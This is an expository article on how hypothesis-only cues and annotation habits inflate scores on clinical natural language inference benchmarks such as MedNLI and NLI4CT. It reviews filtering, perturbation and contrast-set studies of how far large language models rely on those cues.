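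Some of these cues reflect real medical knowledge. MIMIC-III covers intensive care patients, and a doctor who knew only that would also guess that a patient's heart rhythm was abnormal. The same guess would usually be wrong in a general practice, where most patients' results are normal. MedNLI exaggerates the pattern even for intensive care patients, because the writers needed a false sentence for every premise and "normal" was a quick way to contradict an abnormal finding.

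### Three habits of the writers

Word counts cannot show how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so Herlihy and Rudinger also looked for patterns in premise-hypothesis pairs. They used software to link the words in each text to Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a catalogue that arranges medical terms in a hierarchy. For example, diabetes mellitus (C19.246) falls under endocrine system diseases (C19). A program can use these codes to recognize when one term is broader than another.

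| Habit | What the pair must contain | Most common label | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym (a more general term) | The hypothesis has a broader term for something in the premise, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin | Entailment, 45.2% | 59.15 |
| Probable cause | The premise has a condition, drug or procedure, and the hypothesis has a possible cause, such as smoking, alcoholism or obesity | Neutral, 57.8% | 111.05 |
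| Everything is fine | Both texts share a term, and the hypothesis adds a negation or a word such as "normal" | Contradiction, 83.8% | 874.71 |

The last column gives the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the labels depart from an even split. It is the sum of (*O* − *E*)²/*E* over the three labels, where *O* is the observed number of pairs with a label and *E* is the number expected if a third of the pairs had each label. The largest of the three p-values is about 10⁻¹³, so chance is not a plausible explanation for any of the habits.

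These shortcuts differ greatly in strength. A model that answered "entailment" whenever the hypothesis contained a more general term would be right on only 45.2% of those pairs, while one that answered "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis described the patient as fine would be right on about 83%.

Herlihy and Rudinger do not report how many pairs fit each habit, but their figures set an upper limit. If a share *s* of *n* pairs has the most common label, chi-squared is smallest when the other two labels split the rest evenly, which gives

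χ² ≥ n × [3s² + 1.5(1 − s)² − 1].

The published values give at most about 930 hypernym pairs, 410 probable-cause pairs and 760 everything-is-fine pairs, which together make up no more than 15% of MedNLI. The habits as measured are therefore too rare to explain most of the classifier's success, although the matching software probably missed many cases.

The measurements are also approximate. Herlihy and Rudinger describe the probable-cause habit as writing a hypothesis that explains the condition in the premise. Their program looks for terms of the right kind, such as smoking, but does not check whether they would explain the patient's condition.

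Replacing a specific term with its hypernym can be a valid inference. A patient who takes clindamycin takes an antibiotic, and a model that reads the premise and the hypothesis and draws this conclusion is reasoning correctly. The model takes a shortcut when it treats a general word such as "antibiotic" as a sign of entailment without checking the premise for a matching drug.

### Did the instructions cause the habits?

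The three examples in the clinicians' instructions resemble the three habits. "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" replaces diabetes with a more general term, and the sentence about normal insulin levels says that everything is fine. "Patient has hypertension" matches the probable-cause habit less closely, because high blood pressure often accompanies diabetes but does not cause it. This example is closer to the common conditions on the neutral word list.

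The resemblance is consistent with priming, in which people copy the pattern of examples they have just seen. It does not prove priming, because every clinician worked from the same instructions, so there was no comparison group without examples. The task itself could also produce the habits. A writer in a hurry can get a definitely true sentence by making the premise vaguer, and a false one by negating it. SNLI's writers had similar habits, but they had also seen an example of a general sentence, so comparing the two datasets does not separate the explanations.

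Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested priming more directly in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, though not on NLI. Across 14 datasets, most of them for question answering, an average of 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one dominant pattern, and about 61% of the items people then wrote had it too. In a small experiment, ten participants also wrote questions from instructions with or without examples. In questions about how long events last, the wording "how long" appeared in 68% of those written with examples and 38% of those written without. For a second task, the dominant wording appeared in 32% and 8%, respectively.

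The examples in MedNLI's instructions therefore probably strengthened the writers' habits. But the pattern appears in 38% of questions without any prompting, so much of it comes from the task itself, and an experiment with ten people gives only a rough estimate of how much each contributes. Such patterns can also arise without haste or fatigue. Proebsting (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, found giveaway words in hypotheses written by GPT-4 and two other language models.

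### Separating easy items from difficult ones

Herlihy and Rudinger next tried to separate the items that cues give away from the rest. They used AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, an algorithm that repeatedly removes whatever simple classifiers find predictable. With their settings, it works as follows:

1. Turn each item into a list of numbers by averaging the vectors of its words. A word's vector is a numerical summary of how it is used, in this case in MIMIC-III notes.
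2. Pick 5,620 items at random, train a simple linear classifier on them, and have it predict the labels of all the other items. Do this 64 times with a new random selection each time.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the total number of predictions for it.
4. Move the 500 most predictable items to the easy set, provided that each has a score of at least 0.75.
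5. Start again from step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than 500 items reach 0.75 or when the remainder has shrunk to about 5,620. Whatever is left is the difficult set.

In the first round, a typical item is left out of training about 38 times. If the classifiers label it correctly 32 of those times, its score is 0.84, and it can move to the easy set.

AFLite's classifiers don't need a list of known artifacts, so it can remove cues that nobody has noticed. Le Bras and colleagues found evidence that it removes real shortcuts. They filtered SNLI down to a third of its size, trained RoBERTa on what was left, and tested it on pairs that McCoy and colleagues built to defeat word-overlap rules. On pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it, accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 88.4% after training on all of SNLI and 56.6% after training on a random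 third. Filtering also raised accuracy on two narrower versions of the rule, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%.

Herlihy and Rudinger filtered MedNLI twice, once using only the hypotheses and once using both the premises and the hypotheses. They trained fastText on the original training set and tested it on each part of the test set.

| What fastText sees | All test items | Easy items | Difficult items | Most common label, difficult items |
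|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Premise and hypothesis | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Without the premises, the score fell from 0.63 on the whole test set to 0.40 on the difficult items. Always choosing the most common label would score 0.37 on those items, so the simple cues barely help there.

### How much the fall to 0.40 shows

The method itself causes some of this drop. The difficult items are the ones that AFLite's classifiers could not predict reliably. Those classifiers are linear models here that use averaged word vectors, and fastText is a very similar model, so it was bound to do worse on these items.

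Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 models and an adapted version of AFLite. They ranked the models on ordinary test sets, then used each model in turn to filter the test sets and ranked all the models again on the remaining items. The model that did the filtering almost always dropped in the ranking. Scores also depended heavily on the filter. Most models got 80% to 90% on the original MultiNLI items, but none got more than 45% on those left by one of the strongest filters.

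The size of MedNLI's difficult set is also uncertain. Herlihy and Rudinger do not report it, but the easy and difficult scores average to the overall score only if about one test item in ten was difficult. That conflicts with the stopping rule, which should have left about four in ten in the difficult set. If the set had only about 140 test items, the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.40 would run from about 0.32 to 0.48, so the true score could be no better than guessing.

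Difficult items may also have doubtful labels. When Phang and colleagues filtered SNLI and MultiNLI, human annotators agreed less about the remaining items as the filtering model got stronger. Le Bras and colleagues found that filtering SNLI with AFLite lowered human accuracy from 88.1% to 77.8% and RoBERTa's from 92.6% to 62.6%. They acknowledge that AFLite may remove items that are easy for good reasons as well as those with giveaway cues. Researchers can look for disputed labels in SNLI and MultiNLI because five people labelled each of the items concerned. MedNLI has only one label per pair, so nobody can tell from the dataset how many of its difficult items are mislabelled.

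In the second row of the table, fastText did worse with the premise (0.51) than without it (0.63). This is because each premise in MedNLI appears three times, once with each label, so no word in a premise favours any label. FastText averages all the words it is given and cannot compare the two texts, so the premises, which average 20 words to the hypotheses' six, only dilute the useful cues in the hypotheses. The lower score reflects this limitation of fastText and does not mean that the premises are uninformative. The best of Romanov and Shivade's baseline networks, which could compare the texts, scored 73.5%.

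Herlihy and Rudinger tested no model stronger than fastText on the difficult items, so their study cannot show whether stronger models depend on the same cues. Results on SNLI pairs whose premises Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote suggest that fastText is a poor guide to how stronger models behave. A version of fastText that saw both texts was right on 16% of these pairs, while RoBERTa averaged 73%. The gap is large, even though the comparison was biased against fastText because the pairs were chosen partly based on its correct answers.

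None of these doubts affect the 62.6%, which Herlihy and Rudinger measured on the whole test set before any filtering.

### How few items need knowledge of diseases

A model can also do well on MedNLI without knowing much about diseases. In 2019 one system reached 98% on an extra test set, which made medical NLI look almost solved. PhysioNet's *MedNLI for Shared Task at ACL BioNLP 2019* describes this set of 405 pairs by the clinicians who created MedNLI. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Disease Knowledge*, Alghanmi, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2021) asked what a reader needs to know to label such items correctly.

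They searched MedNLI and the extra set for entailed pairs whose hypothesis states that the patient has a particular disease. In 259 of these, the premise mentioned the disease, and the reader only had to recognize an abbreviation, a synonym or a rewording, such as "UTI" for urinary tract infection. Another 358 required inferring the disease: 112 from symptoms, 116 from test results, 70 from procedures and 60 from treatments. MedNLI has 4,683 entailed pairs, so at most 8% of them require this kind of inference.

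The 8% leaves out some examples that require medical knowledge. The hypothesis "patient has abnormal lfts" names no disease, but a reader still has to know that ALT and AST are liver enzymes. MedNLI mostly lacks examples that require inferring a diagnosis from evidence.

Alghanmi and colleagues used these pairs to build a harder benchmark, DisKnE (Disease Knowledge Evaluation). For each entailed pair, they made ten false versions, each replacing the disease with a similar one. A model had to decide whether the premise supported the disease in the hypothesis, and its training data never mentioned the diseases it was tested on. Because the phrasing of a hypothesis varied with the type of disease, they also cut each hypothesis down to the disease's name.

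The table shows why this last step was necessary. It gives F1 scores for ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT further trained on MIMIC-III notes. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true pairs the model found. Always answering "yes" would score about 17.

| Evidence in the premise | Full wording, with premise | Full wording, no premise | Disease name only, with premise | Disease name only, no premise |
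|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments | 64 | 65 | 60 | 29 |
| Tests | 41 | 44 | 38 | 18 |
| Procedures | 59 | 52 | 49 | 19 |

With the full wording, ClinicalBERT did about as well without the premise as with it. The cues that separate MedNLI's three labels cannot explain this, because every pair here started as an entailment. A more likely explanation is that a phrase written for one disease sounds slightly wrong with another. For example, "has symptoms of" suits a heart attack better than high cholesterol.

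When each hypothesis was reduced to the name of the disease, scores without the premise dropped sharply, while scores with it fell much less. ClinicalBERT could therefore get useful information from the premises. Scores on the original wording could not establish this, because a model that ignored the premises would have scored about the same.

ClinicalBERT and three similar models did fairly well when they only had to match terms, with F1 scores of 72 to 76, but scored only 31 to 37 when they had to infer a disease from test results. Both ranges are averages weighted by the number of examples of each disease. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones contain far more medical knowledge. But this kind of weakness would barely affect a model's MedNLI score, because failing all 358 pairs that require an inference about a disease would lower its score on the whole dataset by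 less than three percentage points.

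## How much of today's accuracy could come from cues?

The best current models label about 91% of MedNLI pairs correctly with no worked examples in the prompt. A program given only the hypotheses gets 62.6%, so cues in the hypotheses could supply about half of what these models score above chance. A MedNLI score cannot show whether the models use these cues. The most direct evidence comes from tests on everyday English, where current models use such cues but also do well on new pairs written without them.

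### MedNLI scores from 2018 to 2026

Romanov and Shivade's best network reached about 77% accuracy in 2018. Two studies from 2026 give zero-shot scores for large language models. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models on 1,417 of MedNLI's test items, five times each. The other, *HealMed*, covers newer models but far fewer items. The table gives English scores for ten models, in order of release.

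| Model | Released | *HealMed*, 150 items | Yang and colleagues, 1,417 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| MediPhi | February 2025 | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 88.7% | 82.8% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 90.7% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2025 | – | 86.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 91.3% | – |
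| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 85.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 89.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 91.3% | – |

With 150 items, each one is worth two-thirds of a percentage point. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 got 137 right, and GPT-5.4 got 128. The 95% margin of error for a score of 91.3% is

1.96 × √(0.913 × 0.087 / 150) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 points either way. For GPT-5.4 it is 5.7 points. A nine-item lead could therefore be luck, although the models answered the same items, and an item-by-item comparison might still separate them.

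Scores have hardly changed since early 2025. On the *HealMed* sample, o4-mini got 136 items right, one fewer than a model released 14 months later.

MediPhi, a medical model with only 3.8 billion parameters, did as well as GPT-5.4 on this MedNLI sample. But on the 75 medical board exam questions in *HealMed* that come from the MedQA dataset, GPT-5.4 scored 92.0% and MediPhi scored 58.7%. Either MedNLI is much less demanding than those questions, or MediPhi's medical training happens to suit MedNLI.

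MediPhi's 86.0% is also hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' 74.0%. If the true figure were 74%, fewer than one in a thousand random samples of 150 items would give 86%, so the studies must differ in some way besides chance, perhaps in the prompt. Six other models tested in both studies also scored higher in *HealMed*, by 0.3 to 5.9 points. Yang and colleagues' study is the better guide to the general level because it is larger, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points for o4-mini.

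### The ceiling that doubtful labels set

Some of the missing 9% may be the fault of the labels. In MedNLI's pilot, two radiologists agreed on roughly 85% of pairs, and no second clinician checked the labels in the final dataset. Suppose that each radiologist chose the best label with probability *a*, that their mistakes were independent, and that the mistakes fell evenly on the other two labels. Then

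*a*² + (1 − *a*)²/2 = 0.85, which gives *a* ≈ 0.92.

If the final labels are equally reliable, a model that always chose the best label would match only about 92% of them.

This figure is rough because it attributes disagreements equally to errors by the writer of a pair and errors by the colleague who read it. The ceiling would be 100% if the writers were always right and 85% if they were wrong in every disagreement. The pilot also involved only two of the four clinicians who wrote the dataset. Still, 92% is close enough to the top scores that the best models may have little room left to improve.

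Cues can raise a model's score above this ceiling because they indicate which label the writer intended, even where the premise does not support it. A model that has learned the writers' habits can therefore match some of the wrong labels, so a higher score near the top of the scale is not clear evidence of better reading.

### An illustration of inflation

A simple calculation shows how much cues could inflate a score. It is an illustration, not a measurement. FastText's 62.6% is what a premise-blind program would score if cues completely settled a share *c* ≈ 0.44 of the items and it guessed the rest. Now take a model that sees both texts, has an overall accuracy of *A*, and gets every cue item right. Its accuracy on the remaining items is

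*x* = (*A* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy on items that cues do not settle | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| 91.3% | 84% | 7 points |

All the model's errors fall on 56% of the items, so its error rate on those items is about 1.8 times its overall error rate. Overall accuracy therefore overstates accuracy on those items most for weak models.

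The result assumes that items divide cleanly into those settled by cues and the rest, but real cues rarely settle an item. The word "normal", for example, makes a contradiction more likely without guaranteeing it. The value of *c* could also be too low, because fastText is a simple program and a stronger one might find more cues. If a model that couldn't see the premise reached 72%, as RoBERTa did on SNLI, *c* would be 0.58, and a model with 90% accuracy overall would score only 76% on the remaining items.

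The most important assumption is that the model gets every cue item right. Consider two models that both score 90% on MedNLI. One reads every premise and gets 90% of both kinds of item right. The other uses cues, and gets all the cue items and 82% of the others right. The 62.6% that fastText gets from the hypotheses doesn't show which model uses cues, because it measures only how much a program could get right from the wording.

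A zero-shot model may also have learned fewer of MedNLI's cues than fastText, which was trained on the dataset's training set. Some cues, such as the link between negation and contradiction, are common to many NLI datasets, but others may be specific to the four clinicians who wrote MedNLI's hypotheses.

### What happens when words are removed

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its input. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models by deleting all the nouns from each pair, deleting all the verbs, shuffling the words, or removing the premise, and then checking how much accuracy remained. They ran four open models themselves (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3). The other four (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7) were hosted on a provider's machines.

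Deleting nouns ought to make most pairs very hard to classify. For example, the premise "The doctor saw three patients before lunch" and the hypothesis "The doctor never saw any patients" become "The saw three before" and "The never saw any". A reader can no longer tell who saw whom, but "never" still points to contradiction.

The researchers measured the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

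R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_clean is the score on the intact text, s_pert is the score on the altered text, and *c* is now the score expected from chance (one third for NLI). An R of 100 means no loss, and 0 means a fall to chance. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 87.8% on intact pairs and 72.8% without nouns, so its R is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72.

Raw accuracy can mislead because models tend to repeat one answer when given damaged text. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI items and, by raw accuracy, kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they had a model's scores for each possible answer. They subtracted each label's average score across all items before choosing the highest, which raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retained share to 49%.

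When nouns were removed, RoBERTa and the seven language models that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI. On ANLI, a benchmark designed to contain fewer cues, they kept only 14% to 29%. Model size made little difference, with the two OLMo models keeping 68% and 70% on MultiNLI.

Over three rounds, people wrote ANLI's hypotheses to fool strong models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that a premise-blind model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 62% on MultiNLI but only 29% to 33% on the three ANLI rounds, which is no better than chance. ANLI has weak cues of its own, since premise-blind scores on it rose to between 43% and 50% when the training data included ANLI.

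The difference between the two benchmarks fits the idea that cues keep MultiNLI scores high, but it may also arise because ANLI items depend more on specific details. Deleting all the numbers reduced the four open models' above-chance performance by 2% to 4% on MultiNLI and by 29% to 35% on ANLI. Removing nouns may therefore destroy more of the information needed to answer without cues on ANLI than on MultiNLI.

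Removing the premise is a cleaner test, because the model can then no longer compare the two texts. Given only the hypothesis, six models kept 17% to 39% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI. A simple classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses scored 54.3%, which is about 38% of the above-chance performance of a model that scores 89%. Only the larger OLMo model kept that much. The other five got less from the hypotheses than a trained classifier could, which is a good reason not to treat such a classifier's score as a measure of how much a zero-shot model gets from the hypothesis alone.

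### Memory or shortcuts?

MultiNLI has been on the internet for years, so a model might do well on damaged items because it remembers the originals. If so, items that appeared in its training data should survive damage better than items that did not. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three indicators of contamination:

- They hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. It recovered 43% to 70% of the words in sentence-pair tasks, but mostly by copying them from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and MultiNLI did not stand out.
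- They measured how predictable each item's least likely words were to a model, since a text seen in training should contain fewer surprises. For the larger OLMo model, the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most familiar. Their premises come from Wikipedia, so the model had probably seen the source articles and not the benchmark.
- They searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo version for exact runs of 13 words. They found 72% and 71% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of MultiNLI's. Long hypotheses from either benchmark rarely appeared.

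By these measures, the models had been trained on more of ANLI's text than of MultiNLI's, yet they did much worse on damaged ANLI items. Exposure made no consistent difference within each benchmark either. The researchers compared items whose premises they had found in the training data with items whose premises they had not. Of 80 such comparisons, seven showed statistically significant differences, which went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four.

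The search covers only exact matches and one family of models. Memorization still looks unlikely to be the main explanation for the open models' results, but it remains possible for the hosted models because their providers don't publish the training data.

The risk of contamination is probably lower for MedNLI. It was the only one of Yang and colleagues' 11 source datasets that was not openly accessible. Researchers must obtain it through PhysioNet, under a licence for credentialed users. Developers can still train on its training set, as Yang and colleagues did when they fine-tuned four small models of their own. This is legitimate and leaves the test items unseen, but it exposes a model to thousands of examples of MedNLI's wording.

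If models rely on shortcuts, removing parts of the input should reduce their accuracy less on items whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis called a MultiNLI item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard otherwise. The two OLMo models lost 4.0 and 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones without nouns, and 17 to 18 points less without the premise. Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern without nouns, but the difference was only 2 points.

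The other five models did not follow this pattern consistently. Muse Glimmer showed it only for missing verbs and shuffled words, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only for a missing premise. In GPT-4o, easy items lost 9.2 points more than hard ones when nouns were removed, the opposite of the prediction. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. The researchers suggest that the hosted models may use cues that their classifier cannot detect, such as words shared by the two sentences, which is possible but is a guess made after seeing the results.

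### New pairs with and without cues

A stronger test needs items that no model can have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia articles and news pages written after September 1, 2026, and had two language models that were not being tested write hypotheses for them. The models wrote some hypotheses following MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and others following instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers then labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label.

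Their labels matched the intended label on 85.6% of these pairs, close to the agreement between MedNLI's two radiologists. Unlike MedNLI's creators, the researchers dropped the disputed pairs. They kept 368 pairs: 168 in MultiNLI's style, 148 without cues, and 52 made from earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia articles.

The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 41.9% on the cue-free ones, confirming that the two styles differed. For each of the eight models, the table's first column of figures gives accuracy on intact cue-free pairs, and the others give R, the share of above-chance performance retained.

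| Model | Cue-free, intact (accuracy) | MultiNLI style, no nouns | Cue-free, no nouns | MultiNLI style, only nouns and verbs | Cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0% | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6% | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0% | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
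| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6% | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2% | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9% | 50 | 42 | – | – |

Without nouns, every model kept more of its performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs. Memorization cannot explain this, because the pairs were new. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes function words such as "not", "no" and "never", this result reversed in all seven models tested. Removing nouns also lowered performance by 11 to 28 points less on the MultiNLI-style pairs that the classifier got right than on the rest, and this time the hosted models showed the effect too.

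The reversal is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it may seem. Deleting "not" changes what a sentence means, so a careful reader would also mislabel pairs that depend on it. The result shows where information about the label is found in MultiNLI-style pairs, but a model could be using that information properly, by comparing the negation with the premise.

With the text intact, all eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free pairs, so they can draw the right inference without the familiar cues. On the MultiNLI-style pairs they scored 98% to 100%, an advantage of only 1 to 5 points. This small difference is the closest thing here to a direct measure of how much cues inflate current models' scores. When models have the full text, they may seldom need the cues that they use when half the words are missing.

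These pairs were easy, though. The volunteers spent a median of 21 seconds on each, and most pairs had only one volunteer's label. Scores were so close to 100% that the test could not have shown a large advantage from cues, even if harder pairs would. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so cues were not the only difference between the two styles. Short, clear sentences from Wikipedia also lack the abbreviations and omissions that make clinical notes difficult.

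Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasoned before answering, departed from the general pattern on the older benchmarks. It scored higher on intact ANLI (77.9%) than on intact MultiNLI (71.8%). Without nouns, it kept 38% of its above-chance performance on ANLI and 43% on MultiNLI, while the other models kept at least one and a half times as large a share on MultiNLI as on ANLI, and most kept at least twice as large a share. Reasoning might lead a model to check the premise more carefully. But this evidence comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, and on the new pairs Grok 4.7 benefited from cues as the other models did.

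### Answering from general knowledge

A model can also answer correctly without the text because it has already learned the fact. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions paired with passages from research papers. They used 1,519 yes/no questions and removed or damaged only the passages. The question corresponds to the hypothesis and the passage to the premise.

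The models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Without the passage, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. On MultiNLI, the same models kept 26% to 51% without the premise. Removing every passage lowered GPT-4o's AUC by only five points.

Biomedical knowledge is the most likely explanation for this. A question such as whether metformin lowers blood sugar has the same answer whichever paper comes with it. Wording cues do not explain the result, because a classifier trained on the questions alone scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% from always giving the most common answer. The researchers also found no sign of memorized items, although there were too few recent yes/no questions to check those separately.

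Determining whether a patient takes metformin requires that patient's record, because general knowledge only shows how common the drug is among people with diabetes. Suppose that 80% of patients with some condition take a particular drug. A model that ignores the notes and always answers "yes" will be right for those patients and wrong for the other 20%. That 20% includes people whose doctors stopped the drug after a bad reaction, and for them the mistake could be dangerous.

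A reader can legitimately use medical knowledge to interpret the record, since a different record would still lead to a different answer. Relying on that knowledge becomes a problem when the answer would stay the same whatever the record contained.

Most of the models tested on BioASQ also answered "yes" more often as the passages got worse. They still got 97% to 100% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" right, and nearly all the accuracy they lost was on questions whose correct answer was "no". Qwen3.8-27B was the exception and lost accuracy on both. If a model behaved this way when matching patients to trials, it would be more likely to report that a patient met a criterion when the patient's record contained little information. However, BioASQ allows only two answers, and a model that could also choose "not enough information" might be less prone to this.

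Strong general knowledge does not guarantee that a model will use a patient's details well. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language materials, though not on NLI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored at least 0.975 for knowledge of guidelines but only 0.18 to 0.45 on real-world laboratory cases. In those cases, they had more trouble applying clinical information than finding it, averaging 0.17 for matching it to the right evidence and 0.77 for identifying it.

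### The missing test on MedNLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test MedNLI, and the MedNLI scores in *HealMed* and from Yang and colleagues come from models given both the record and the hypothesis. Running the same models on the hypotheses alone would show how accurate they are without the record. If a model at 91.3% kept 17% to 39% of its accuracy above chance, as models did on MultiNLI, it would score between 43% and 56%, less than fastText's 62.6%. The true figure could be higher, because a model may also have learned which conditions are common in intensive care patients.

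A score near chance would be reassuring, since it would mean that the model had little besides the premise to rely on. A high score would be harder to interpret because it could come from wording cues or from medical knowledge. It also would not prove that the model ignores the premise when it has one, as Srikanth and Rudinger's results for RoBERTa show.

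## Do models' answers follow changes in meaning?

A model that reads a clinical trial report should change its answer when a true statement about the trial is reworded to make it false. In a 2024 competition, GPT-4 did so 95% of the time, while another system with a respectable overall score did so only 28% of the time. However, leaning towards answering "contradiction" raises a system's score on the competition's dataset, NLI4CT-P, so a high score is weaker evidence of careful reading than it appears.

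### Statements about breast cancer trials

NLI4CT-P contains altered statements from NLI4CT, an earlier dataset that Jullien, Valentino and colleagues describe in *NLI4CT* (2023). The premises in NLI4CT come from 1,000 breast cancer trial reports on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. Each premise is one of four sections: eligibility criteria, intervention, results or adverse events. Four experts, including organizers of cancer trials, wrote 2,400 statements about these premises. About 60% of the statements concern one trial, and the rest compare two.

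The dataset has no neutral label. If a report lacks the information that a statement would lead a reader to expect, the label is usually contradiction. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a statement that a trial has two separate cohorts. The report lists a single daily dose of one drug and no second group, so the label is contradiction.

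The experts first wrote a true statement, then rewrote it to make it false while keeping its style and length. For example, "more patients in cohort 1 had nausea" might become "fewer patients in cohort 1 had nausea". Most words then appear once with each label, so they don't help a model predict the label. MedNLI's clinicians wrote each false sentence from scratch, so habits such as calling everything normal were more likely to affect the wording.

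Three volunteers relabelled 100 test statements and matched the experts' labels 85% of the time on average.

### What a model can guess without the report

The first models did poorly. BioBERT and BioMegatron, both trained on biomedical text, had the best F1 scores, at 0.644. Half the statements are true. If a program always answers "entailment", half its answers are right (a precision of 0.5) and it finds every true statement (a recall of 1), so its F1 is

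2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.667.

None of the early models beat that. *SemEval-2023 Task 7* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) reports that most systems in a competition on the dataset did not clearly beat it either, and that several answered "entailment" almost every time. The winner scored 0.856, and its accuracy was close to the volunteers' 85%.

Jullien and colleagues also ran a statement-only baseline, the equivalent of a hypothesis-only one. BERT was right on 60.6% of the test items when given the statements alone, but on 55.0% when given the reports as well. Many reports were too long for BERT's input limit, which may be one reason they didn't help.

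The dataset paper draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. It attributes the models' results entirely to artifacts, but also concludes that the dataset has few artifacts, because the statement-only F1 of 0.626 is lower than the score for always answering "entailment". That is the wrong comparison, since always giving that answer inflates F1. Accuracy is more informative. BERT's accuracy of 60.6% was 21% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while fastText got 44% of the way on MedNLI.

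Rewriting the true statements therefore probably removed some cues. But NLI4CT has only 1,700 training statements, compared with MedNLI's 11,232, so a classifier also had fewer examples from which to learn any remaining cues.

### Five kinds of alteration

A contrast set consists of test items with small, controlled changes whose effect on the correct answer is known. A careful reader can still judge a reworded sentence, unlike one with words deleted, as in the tests on everyday English. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) presents such a set, made from NLI4CT for a second competition. The table shows its alterations of a true statement, "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days".

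| Alteration | Published example | Correct label | Number in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The primary clinical trial's intervention treatment plan has a duration of 14 days" | Entailment | 1,500 |
| Contradictory rephrasing | "The primary clinical trial intervention protocol spans an entire year" | Contradiction | 1,500 |
| Appended definition | A definition of "lacks energy", followed by the original statement | Entailment | 1,500 |
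| Numerical paraphrase | "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts 2 weeks" | Entailment | 224 |
| Numerical contradiction | "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 3 hours" | Contradiction | 276 |

The definitions come from a thesaurus of cancer terms. ChatGPT wrote the other alterations, and people corrected them. The numerical groups are smaller because many statements contain no numbers.

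### Faithfulness and consistency

The organizers scored the alterations with two new measures. Let *y* be an original statement and *x* an altered version, and let *f* be 1 if the system answers "entailment" and 0 if it answers "contradiction". Then

faithfulness = (1/N) Σ |f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|,

where the sum covers the N altered statements whose label differs from the original's and whose original the system judged correctly. It is the share of these cases in which the system changes its answer. For altered statements that keep the original's label,

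consistency = (1/N) Σ (1 − |f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|),

which is the share in which the system's answer stays the same. A system that accepts "14 days" gains on faithfulness if it rejects "3 hours", and loses on consistency if it rejects "2 weeks".

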